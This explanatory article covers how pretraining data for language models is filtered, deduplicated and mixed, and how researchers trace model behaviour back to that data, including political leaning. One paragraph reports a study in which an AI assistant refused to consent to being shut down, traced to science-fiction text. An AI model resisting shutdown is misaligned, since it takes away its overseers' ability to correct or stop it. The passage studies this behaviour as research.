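# How pretraining data shapes language model behaviour, and the debate over documenting it publicly

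## What is pretraining data, and how is it prepared?

Pretraining data is the text a large language model learns from in the first and largest stage of its training. It usually contains trillions of words, mostly from web pages, with smaller amounts of computer code, academic papers, encyclopedias, books and text generated by other models. Developers extract the text, filter it, remove duplicates and decide how much of each kind to include. Both the raw material and these decisions affect the finished model. People debate how far the choice of text shapes what a model knows and how it behaves, and how much developers should publish about what they chose.

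These choices matter because a few teams make them, often for other developers who reuse their datasets, and because reversing them means repeating the most expensive part of training. Developers also leave most of these choices unpublished. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 releases of models with downloadable weights against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining, and the average release met 8.9.

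### Predicting the next token

A language model is a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the phrase "so long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. In practice, models read tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, the model predicts the next token at every position in a real text. Software compares each prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token a little more probable. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that follows. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the next word is "all",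 and −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, if it is "that".

The model learns whatever helps it predict the text, without anyone labelling the text as true, false or undesirable. Continuing "The square root of 4 is" requires some arithmetic, and continuing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" requires a fact about Virginia Woolf. The model can pick up bias in the same way. Jurafsky and Martin also give the example "The professor said that he", and a model that sees many sentences like it may come to associate professors only with men.

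### Pretraining, midtraining and post-training

Developers usually divide training into stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the non-profit Allen Institute for AI trained a family of models and released the data and code for every stage. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining followed, with 100 billion tokens of selected text, and then a further short stage on long documents. These stages produce a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave reliably as an assistant. In post-training, the model learns to do so from example responses, then from pairs of better and worse responses, and then by reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers and receives a reward for good ones.

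Building the base model took over 90 per cent of the computing. For the larger of the two Olmo 3 models, it took about 47 days, compared with about nine for the first round of post-training. A team can rerun post-training from the same base model if it dislikes the result. Further training might compensate for a filter the team regrets applying before pretraining, but the only sure way to undo that choice is to start over.

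Midtraining is the least settled of the three terms. When it begins, according to *ReMiT* (2026), the data usually shifts from general web text towards code, science and worked reasoning, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, falls quickly to near zero. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* that the practice is widespread in leading systems, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that the term has no standard definition and supplies its own. The borders between stages are partly a matter of convention. The Olmo 3 team put instructions and written-out reasoning, the usual material of post-training, into midtraining. *It's All Training* (2026) merges all three stages into one, using a synthetic dataset built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A developer's statement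 about "pretraining data" may therefore include or exclude midtraining, so readers have to check.

### One web page through the pipeline

Suppose a hobbyist publishes a web page explaining how to rebuild the rear hub of a bicycle. The page enters the process when a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, copies it into Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive is published in successive releases, and the same page can appear in more than one. Ettinger and colleagues started from 104 releases, which run to the end of 2024 and contain 252.6 billion documents in total.

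The archive holds the page's code, including menus and adverts, so the next step is to extract the main text. The choice of extraction method has a measurable effect on model performance. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained otherwise identical models of 1.4 billion parameters on the output of three extraction methods. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score, the models scored 24.1 and 24.5 with two specialised extraction programs, and 20.7 with the plain text that Common Crawl supplies.

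The Olmo 3 team next used simple rules to filter the pages. It dropped those whose addresses appeared on a blocklist for spam and adult content, then those that were too short or too long, had too many symbols or too few letters, repeated themselves heavily or contained common spam phrases. The bicycle page passes if it is ordinary prose, but might not if it is mostly part numbers. A small classifier then identified each page's language, and the team kept only the English pages, which left 38.8 billion documents. If the hobbyist had written in Chinese, this step would have removed the page. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company JD.com, describes a pipeline that kept both English and Chinese and used a further classifier to find text that the company's policies prohibit.

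Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, reduced these to 9.7 billion. Removing exact copies accounted for most of the reduction, bringing the count to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies accounted for most of the rest. If three other sites have reposted the bicycle page under their own headers, the pipeline keeps only the most recently crawled version, which may well be one of the reposts. The dataset then contains the hobbyist's words without the hobbyist's own web address.

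Rules work badly on text that is well formed but contains little information. *FLUX* (2026) explains that developers typically need a quality classifier, a model that scores each document, to deal with such text. The Olmo 3 team trained its classifier using instructions with answers, chatbot conversations and material from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms as positive examples, and general web text as negative examples. "Quality" here means resemblance to the positive examples. A simple explanation of a bicycle hub would probably score well, while a poem or a court record might score badly for reasons unrelated to its merit.

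Classifiers that need a lot of computation tend to run late in preparation so that they have less text to process. *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes preparation as a funnel, in which operations that need little computation run first on enormous volumes of text and larger models run later on the little that is left.

The developers must then decide how much of each kind of text to use. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web documents into 480 groups, made up of 24 topics with 20 bands of quality in each. They set the topic proportions by training many tiny models of 30 million parameters on different mixtures, fitting equations that predict test results from the proportions, and choosing the mixture with the best predicted average. The tests covered mathematics, code and question answering, and the chosen mixture gave science and software far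 more weight than they have on the web.

Within each topic, the team then repeated the highest-scoring documents. An average of two copies per document doubles the topic's tokens. In one of the team's examples, the bottom 40 per cent of documents are left out and the top 5 per cent appear seven times. The bicycle page could therefore appear in the training text anywhere from zero to seven times, depending on its score.

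Web pages from this process supplied 76.1 per cent of the final mix. Academic PDFs supplied 13.6 per cent and code 6.9 per cent, with mathematical pages, scientific preprints and encyclopedias making up the rest. The team made separate decisions for each source. It removed PDFs containing personal information unless that type of document was meant for the public, so it would keep a conference paper listing its authors' names and employers but remove a bank statement. Other mixes use a smaller share of web pages. One, which Li and colleagues took from Meta's first Llama model and a dataset modelled on it, was 67 per cent Common Crawl and 33 per cent Wikipedia, books, question-and-answer sites, preprints and code.

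Synthetic text, which a model writes or rewrites, now makes up a large share of the data, especially late in the process. It accounted for more than half of the Olmo 3 midtraining mix, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* reports more than 60 per cent for the same stage. One Olmo 3 dataset consists of Reddit discussions that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned into multiple-choice questions. For another, the team liked an existing set of rewritten mathematics pages, but it carried licence restrictions because Llama models had done the rewriting. The team therefore made its own version with Qwen3, another developer's model.

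Few developers do all of this work from scratch. Pipelines for Common Crawl differ in how they filter text and remove duplicates, but *FLUX* describes their core design as largely the same. Developers also reuse finished datasets. About 70 per cent of the 12.5 trillion tokens in *Motif 3* (2026) come from Nemotron, a collection of datasets that the chipmaker Nvidia prepared and released. Nemotron is also the main source of English web text and code in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the Korean company SK Telecom. A filtering threshold chosen by a few engineers at Nvidia can therefore affect the training data of several unrelated models.

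### How much text the filters remove

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much text each standard filtering step removes. They ran five filters on a random sample of about 670 million tokens. The sample came from a pool of some 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens, that Li and colleagues assembled from all of Common Crawl before 2023.

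| Filter | Tokens kept |
|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% |
| No excessive repetition | 45.3% |
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb-style rules (the three filters above and others like them) | 13% |
| Full DCLM-Baseline pipeline (those rules, deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

The first three filters each ran separately on the whole sample. If they were independent, applying all three would leave about 6 per cent of the text. The RefinedWeb-style rules include all three and more, yet they leave 13 per cent, so the same documents must often fail several filters. For example, a page in Indonesian fails the first filter and usually the third.

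The language filter makes the largest single cut, removing nearly 72 per cent of the tokens because a classifier does not rate them as English. It removes this text regardless of quality, so the discard figures do not measure how much of the web is rubbish. Deduplication and the quality classifier then remove about five-sixths of what the rules leave.

The pipeline removes an even larger share of the text when it is run on the entire pool. DCLM-Baseline, the dataset that Li and colleagues made this way, holds 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6 per cent of the pool's tokens. The share is probably lower partly because duplicates are more common in the whole archive than in a small sample. The Olmo 3 figures are similar, though they count documents instead of tokens. Of the original 252.6 billion web documents, 3.15 billion contributed to the final mix, or about one in eighty. Mohri and colleagues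 doubt that removing so much makes a better model in very large training runs.

### Provenance, curation and documentation

Discussions of training data often confuse provenance, curation and documentation. Provenance is where a text came from, including who wrote it, how the developer obtained it and on what terms. Curation is what the developer did to the text afterwards, including all the steps above. Documentation is the written account of either. Curation can make provenance harder to trace, as in the bicycle page example, where deduplication keeps a repost and drops the original.

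Meta's Llama models show why provenance, curation and documentation need to be considered separately. The Llama 1 report named the sources of the training text, gave the proportion of each and described the processing, so readers could learn something about both provenance and curation. The Llama 2 documentation met none of the three criteria on data processing that Islam and Zaman applied. They stress that a score of zero means insufficient disclosure and does not show that the developer skipped the step. Meta very probably filtered the Llama 2 data but did not adequately document how. The Llama 3.1 report met all three processing criteria but none of the seven on how the developer acquired the data. It gave proportions for broad categories of text but, unlike the Llama 1 report, did not name the sources.

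Developers who publish their training data do not always describe what is in it. The 14 most open releases in the audit all met the criteria for reproducing the data and for access to the training code, but none met the criterion for reporting how much of the text is in each language. An outsider with enough computing power could work out those amounts from the data.

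## How can a behaviour be traced to the data?

An outsider who has the training data can count what is in it, but showing that something in it caused a particular behaviour is harder, because the model also learned from billions of other documents. Suppose a model tells people to pack a bicycle's rear hub with the wrong grease, and someone suspects it learned this from a hobbyist's web page. A developer could retrain the model without the page and see whether the answer changes. A researcher could count how many pages in the training data recommend that grease, and check whether the model tends to repeat common advice. Someone with the model's parameters could estimate mathematically how much the page affected the answer. Anyone with a searchable copy of the training data could look for the model's wording in it.

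That order runs roughly from the strongest evidence to the weakest. Where counting and estimating belong is debatable, because a count can be accurate but shows only a correlation, while an estimate of influence measures a causal effect but may be very inaccurate.

### Controlled comparisons

In a controlled comparison, researchers train otherwise identical models on datasets that differ in one respect, as Li and colleagues did with their three methods of extracting text. If the models differ by more than chance would produce, the difference in the data is the cause.

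Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons on a large scale in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the training text, so two models trained on the same data with different seeds score differently. At the largest size, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 percentage points for some datasets, so a one-point gap between two single runs may be due to chance.

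Researchers tested whether experiments on small models can identify the best data for a larger one. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave better results at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion. It did in about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Small experiments can therefore help a developer on a limited budget choose data, though they would lead to the wrong choice in about one pair in five.

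Training a model from scratch takes a lot of computation, but some variants need less. In *Rewriting History* (2025), researchers edit some of the training text and resume training from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) isolates a single passage of 194 tokens by comparing two runs that were identical down to the last bit at step 199, then differed in one row of one batch. Repeating this for every document in a corpus would take billions of runs.

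Removing exactly one thing from the data is also hard. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on facts linking two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They then deleted every sentence that mentioned both entities and trained again. They also deleted sentences that mentioned only one, unless that entity was too common. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the original text fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. Some evidence for the facts probably survived the filter, and the model may have guessed some facts from general patterns. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) likewise found that deleting sentences that mention both entities does not guarantee that the fact is gone.

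The data's effect on grammar was easier to isolate. Words such as "anymore" normally need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore". When Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences with this construction from the training data, their largest model's accuracy in telling correct from incorrect uses fell from 86 to 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

### Counting how often something occurs

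Frequency studies compare how often something appears in the data with what the model does. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) applied this to trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For the question "Where was Dante born?", they counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. To find these mentions, they ran named-entity recognition software on 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

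BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when its pretraining data contained about ten relevant documents, and more than 55 per cent when it contained about 10,000. These counts are a rough measure, because when researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, 33 per cent of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained something relevant.

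Kandpal and colleagues used human answers to a second set of questions to check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. People did best on the questions about rare facts, but they could read the background text, so this tests whether the questions were clear more than whether the facts were hard to learn.

As a stronger check, the team trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They then took 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every relevant document and trained a second model on what remained. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on those that had few, which the first model had mostly got wrong. This makes it likely that the relevant documents caused the first model's higher accuracy on common questions.

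However, the deletions removed about 30 per cent of C4, so the second model also trained for 30 per cent fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. A third model, trained without a random 30 per cent, would have separated the two effects. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* reports a control of this kind for Persian text, in which removing a similar amount of text while leaving the factual evidence in place barely changed accuracy.

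How often something is mentioned can also correlate with the right answer. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI. Larger countries tended to be mentioned more often, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. A model asked which of two countries is larger could therefore often be right by picking the one mentioned more often in its training data, without having learned either country's area.

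Some mentions also count more than others. *LMEnt* (2025), which introduces a set of models trained on an annotated copy of Wikipedia, reports that models learn a fact better when the text names the entities outright. For example, a model may learn less about Dante from ten pages that call him "he" than from ten that use his name.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one document counted for slightly more or less in training. In the form used by Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, the influence of a document z on a measured output f is:

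influence = −∇f(θ) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

θ is the model's parameters, and f might be the logarithm of the probability of a particular answer. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) measures how the loss on document z changes with each parameter, and ∇f(θ) does the same for f. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the current parameters. Multiplying by its inverse accounts for the other documents, which constrain some parameters more than others. With this choice of f, a positive result means the document makes the answer more probable. Dividing the influence by the number of training documents gives the predicted effect of adding one copy of z, and reversing the sign gives the predicted effect of removing one.

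For example, suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, and learns from 100 numbers by minimising half the squared error, which sets θ to their average, 50. Let f be θ itself, and add the number 151 to the data. The gradient of the loss on the new number is 50 − 151 = −101 and the Hessian is 1, so the influence is 101 and the predicted change is 101/100, or 1.01. The average of all 101 numbers is 51, so the actual change is exactly 1.

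The estimate is good here because there is one best value of θ and training reaches it. A language model has many equally good parameter settings, and developers stop training before it has fully settled. Grosse and colleagues therefore treat their scores as approximations of the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the finished model would change if it were adjusted to fit the document better while its parameters and other predictions stayed close to their original values. This differs from retraining without the document, and the team expected the method to miss large reorganisations during training.

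The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, which makes it too big to compute for a large model. Grosse and colleagues approximated it with a method called EK-FAC and applied it to models of 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they looked for the training passages that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top 20 passages merely shared short strings of words with the answer, such as "continue existing" in an article about coalition politics. For the largest, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the second was about a man close to death in a desert. They concluded that such role-play comes from imitating similar behaviour in the training text, not from sophisticated planning.

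Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to compare factual recall with reasoning. They scored 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) for their influence on how two Cohere models answered 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions each. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of factual questions with the 7-billion-parameter model and 30 per cent with the 35-billion-parameter one. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for these questions often showed how to carry out the same procedure with other numbers.

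Both teams searched only a sample of the training data, but Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all 160 billion tokens of C4 for an 8-billion-parameter model. They used TrackStar, a method that compresses the gradients, which still took up 87 terabytes. They compared TrackStar with an ordinary keyword search on 5,415 facts. The keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact, placing one in the top ten for 84.5 per cent of facts, against 51.5 per cent for TrackStar. But when the team gave the model one extra training step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for the keyword search's passages.

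The text that states a fact is often not the text that most affects the answer. When the model correctly gave Addis Ababa as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, the passage ranked most influential was about a Californian professor called Alemayehu Mariam. The model had probably learned where people with that first name tend to come from. Some results look like noise, such as a podcast listing that ranked first for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit.

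In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested how well such scores predict the results of actual retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on Wikipedia text, and measured the correlation between each method's predictions and the results of 400 retrained models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the method ranked the outcomes perfectly.

| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
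|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of training | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

The methods that researchers have applied to large models are therefore the least accurate in this test, and MAGIC has to follow the whole training run. Scores can still be useful when their correlations are low. In a fine-tuning test, Ruis and colleagues found that removing the documents with the highest EK-FAC scores reduced accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random. The scores seem better for finding documents worth investigating than for measuring how much each one mattered.

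Attribution methods are less accurate when many documents repeat the same fact, which is common in web text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts so that they knew which documents had taught each one. The attribution method EK-FAC recovered 70 per cent of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but 45 per cent when each appeared in 50 differently worded documents.

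Part of the problem is that the usual gradient for each token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. When the model predicts a fact with 99 per cent confidence, this factor reduces the gradient a hundredfold. Averaging over a long document then makes the remaining signal hard to detect. Removing the factor and scoring only the most influential tokens improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

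The unit of text also matters in real interventions. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, discuss an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a model that produced toxic text. Deleting the 10 per cent of documents with the highest influence scores cut toxicity by at most 10 per cent, while suppressing about 2 per cent of individual tokens during training cut it by a factor of four to ten. Matlin and colleagues also point out that a document's past influence does not show how useful it would be in a later training run, since the model may already have learned what it could from the document.

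### Text matching

Text matching searches the corpus for passages that also appear in a model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo models across 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Its index sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. To find the longest match for part of an answer, the program looks up where that part would fall in the order and checks the entries on either side. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and displays up to ten documents for each. Tracing an average answer of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

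If a model states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open a page in the training data with the same words and judge whether it is reliable. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output or as evidence for it. The model might have produced a common phrase even if any one page containing it had been missing from the data.

Failing to find a match also proves little, because a model can paraphrase. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a match into shorter pieces that many files share, so for passages longer than 15 tokens the tool often failed to rank the true source first. In the bicycle example, a search would miss advice that the model had reworded.

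### From experiments to deployed assistants

Most controlled comparisons use models far smaller than the ones people talk to. The 80 per cent success rate that Magnusson and colleagues found is for a step from 150 million to 1 billion parameters, and it may not hold for a model hundreds of times larger. The shutdown example gives a reason for doubt, because the kind of text that mattered changed with the size of the model. A small model may also fail to show an effect because it cannot yet do the task.

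Post-training comes between the pretraining data and the behaviour that users see. It can mask a tendency of the base model, for instance by teaching it to refuse certain requests, or amplify one by rewarding it. Grosse and colleagues took the shutdown answer from a fine-tuned assistant but computed influence on smaller base models. They say this helps explain why the assistant was able to give that answer, but not why it gave that one rather than another. Effects of pretraining can survive post-training, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found for text about AI, but a study of only the base model cannot show whether they do.

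Many studies also measure behaviour with multiple-choice tests, which take little compute and suit small models. All ten tests in *DataDecide* are multiple-choice. These tests show how a model ranks a few answers by probability, which is quite different from whether it flatters users or helps with a fraud. The format can create effects of its own. In the Wikipedia experiment, removing text about Warsaw taught the model nothing new about Prague, but made it more likely to name Prague as the Czech capital because a competing option had become weaker.

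### Why researchers rely on open corpora

All of these methods need the training text or a good substitute for it. Counting and matching need the whole corpus, influence functions also need the model's parameters, and MAGIC and SOURCE need checkpoints from training. Quirke and colleagues note that outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE on models such as Llama and Qwen only for fine-tuning they do themselves, because the developers release only the finished parameters. The influence studies at Anthropic and Cohere used private data, but their teams included company staff.

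When a model's training data is unpublished, researchers can sometimes use a public dataset as a substitute. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's training data, so Kandpal and colleagues estimated its document counts by scaling up those from a public dataset. They put the results in an appendix because the estimates were uncertain. The approach is reasonable for common facts, because counts for the same trivia questions were similarly ranked across five public datasets, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. It would not reveal an unusual filter or a small private source, which outsiders would most need to know about.

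A developer could allow some checks without publishing its corpus. It could run a tool like OLMoTrace on its own data and show users the matches, or at least let people check whether a particular document, such as the hobbyist's page, was in the training data.

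## What does the choice of sources change?

In 2023, developers chose their sources largely by intuition and precedent. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues tested some of those intuitions in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on datasets that differed in the age of the text, its sources, or how strictly the team filtered it.

The *Guide* used two public datasets: C4, which contains web pages from Common Crawl, and the Pile, a collection of 22 sources including web pages, books, code, legal texts and research papers. After pretraining, it fine-tuned every model on the same examples for a given task and then measured the model's score, so that systematic differences would come from pretraining. The experiments were too expensive to repeat, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, as the repeated runs in *DataDecide* suggest.

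### The age of the text

Longpre and colleagues tested the effect of the pretraining data's age by training four models on versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They evaluated each model on five tasks with dated examples from news, Twitter and science. Scores fell by an average of 0.4 points for each year between the pretraining text and the test. Old fine-tuning examples had a much larger effect, 2.8 points a year, but fine-tuning on examples from the same year as the test did not remove the pretraining effect.

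The model trained on 2022 text did worse than those trained on older text on tests from the Obama years, though scores fell faster when the test was newer than the training text. In a much smaller model, with 20 million parameters, the age of the text had almost no effect. The team concluded that larger models are more sensitive to the age of their data, but they compared only two sizes.

Later work confirmed the main result without any fine-tuning. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate model of 411 million parameters on each year of three web datasets. They then measured how well each model predicted text from every other year, using the excess loss:

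ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. Subtracting L(t, t), the loss of the model trained on text from year t, gives the excess loss, which corrects for some years' text being harder to predict. If a model trained on 2014 text had a loss of 3.2 on 2020 text and the model trained on 2020 text had a loss of 3.1, the excess would be 0.1. In all three datasets, the excess grew steadily with the gap between the training and test years, and it was larger when the test text was later than the training text than when it was earlier.

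Changes in the language and in the world explain only part of this. In 2017, Common Crawl began to include pages within two links of the million most popular websites, and the number of distinct sites in the datasets doubled or tripled. Datasets from 2016 and 2018 therefore differ partly because the crawler visited different sites.

Other studies have qualified the claim that later training cannot fix the problem. *TARDIS* (2025) reports accuracy gains of up to 19.2 per cent from adjusting a model's internal representations towards the target period, without further training. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), researchers took models pretrained on text from different periods and fine-tuned them on text from before 1999. The model whose pretraining period matched the test's still did better than the average of the others, but by less than in an earlier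 study without this fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the pre-1999 text diluted what each model had learned about its own period.

### Adding and removing kinds of text

Longpre and colleagues also sorted the Pile into nine kinds of text and trained nine models, leaving a different kind out of each. They tested the models on 27 sets of questions.

| Text removed | Share of the Pile | Change in average score |
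|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit) | 7% | −1.4 |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 15% | −1.2 |
| Legal | 9% | −0.6 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 |
| Academic | 13% | +0.2 |
| Social media and forums | 1% | +0.4 |

Removing Common Crawl hurt the model most, but it also removed the most text. Relative to the amount of text removed, the harm from removing books was about twice as large as the harm from removing Common Crawl. Web pages and books also contributed most to toxic output, which a later section covers.

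Specialised text sometimes helped with its own subject. Removing PubMed lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8. But removing the academic papers raised scores on academic questions by 2.2, while removing Common Crawl lowered them by 5.9. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books already cover many academic topics. The questions also needed little specialist knowledge beyond what Wikipedia and the web contain, so the academic papers might have helped more on harder questions.

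The team advised developers to collect more books and more varied web pages. The Olmo 3 mix fits half of that advice, since it is mostly web pages but has no separate collection of books.

A later comparison suggests that training on more web text can also make models more likely to repeat common misconceptions. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected the documented features and test scores of 92 open base models. They also had the models generate text without a prompt to help infer what was in their training data. Models that produced more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests for such misconceptions. The team then trained small models to check this, and the results mostly agreed, although on one measure a mix with 50 per cent web text did slightly better than one with 30 per cent.

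### Political leaning

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether partisan text gives a model a political leaning. They continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They then scored the models' responses to the 62 statements of the political compass test, which has a social and an economic scale, each from −10 to 10.

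Training on left-leaning or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same direction as the text, but most of the shifts were small. Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, compared with 0.64 for news. The largest shift, from 2.97 to −3.03, came from left-leaning Reddit forums. Training for longer or on more partisan text did not push the scores to the extremes.

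Even so, the leaning affected other tasks. The team fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation, and those trained on left-leaning text were stricter with right-leaning media and more lenient with left-leaning media. The versions trained on right-leaning text did the opposite. All of these models had finished their original pretraining before they were trained on partisan text, so the experiment shows that such text can shift a model's leaning, but not how much of an ordinary model's leaning comes from its sources.

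Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the political leaning of the training data. They sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, excluding code and mathematics, and used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
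|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example responses | Olmo 3 post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Pairs of responses | Olmo 3 post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Over 90 per cent of the documents in every dataset were neutral. In a check against human labels, the classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be higher.

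For eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the team then calculated the balance of documents for and against and compared it with the models' answers to statements from European voting guides. The average correlation was 0.88. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the four pretraining and midtraining datasets correlate with one another at an average of 0.96, so a model's answers would match another model's data about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues do not claim that the data caused the answers.

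The rival explanation is that post-training causes the slant. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put questions from surveys of American voters to three models before and after post-training. On the scale for the 2022 survey, strong Democrats average about −3. Before post-training, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3 were near the centre and Llama 3.1 70B was at −1.73. Afterwards, all three were at about −2.75, a shift of 3.4 points for Qwen, 2.9 for Falcon and 1.0 for Llama. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found base models near the centre and post-trained models to the left of them.

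However, a base model can score near the centre because its answers are unreliable. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop a fourth model because its base version answered "Support" to every question when that option came first, and "Oppose" to every question when that came first. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) points out that such noise can hide a real leaning.

A base model can also score near the centre because it has learned strong opinions from both sides. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences to complete. The base model continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the conservative think tank's own voice, and "Abortion access in America should be" as a supporter of abortion rights. After post-training, the model responded to political prompts with neutral descriptions or lists of arguments on both sides. Tam suggests that surveys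 may create some of the leaning they measure by making a model agree or disagree when it would otherwise give both sides.

These results suggest that a base model learns many political views from its sources, and that post-training determines which of them users see. Aldahoul and colleagues found that base models were at least as inconsistent as the median voter, while post-trained ones were about as consistent as strong partisans. The post-training examples for Olmo 3 also lean further left than its pretraining text. Some of the effect may be a by-product of training for other goals. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that training for truthfulness makes larger models lean further left. Post-training probably accounts for most of the leaning that surveys find in assistants, but nobody in these studies trained models from scratch on politically different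 sources and then gave them the same post-training.

### State media

The closest thing to that experiment concerns Chinese politics. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public dataset drawn largely from Common Crawl, for long passages that also appear in news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found such passages in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64 per cent of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24 per cent among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions.

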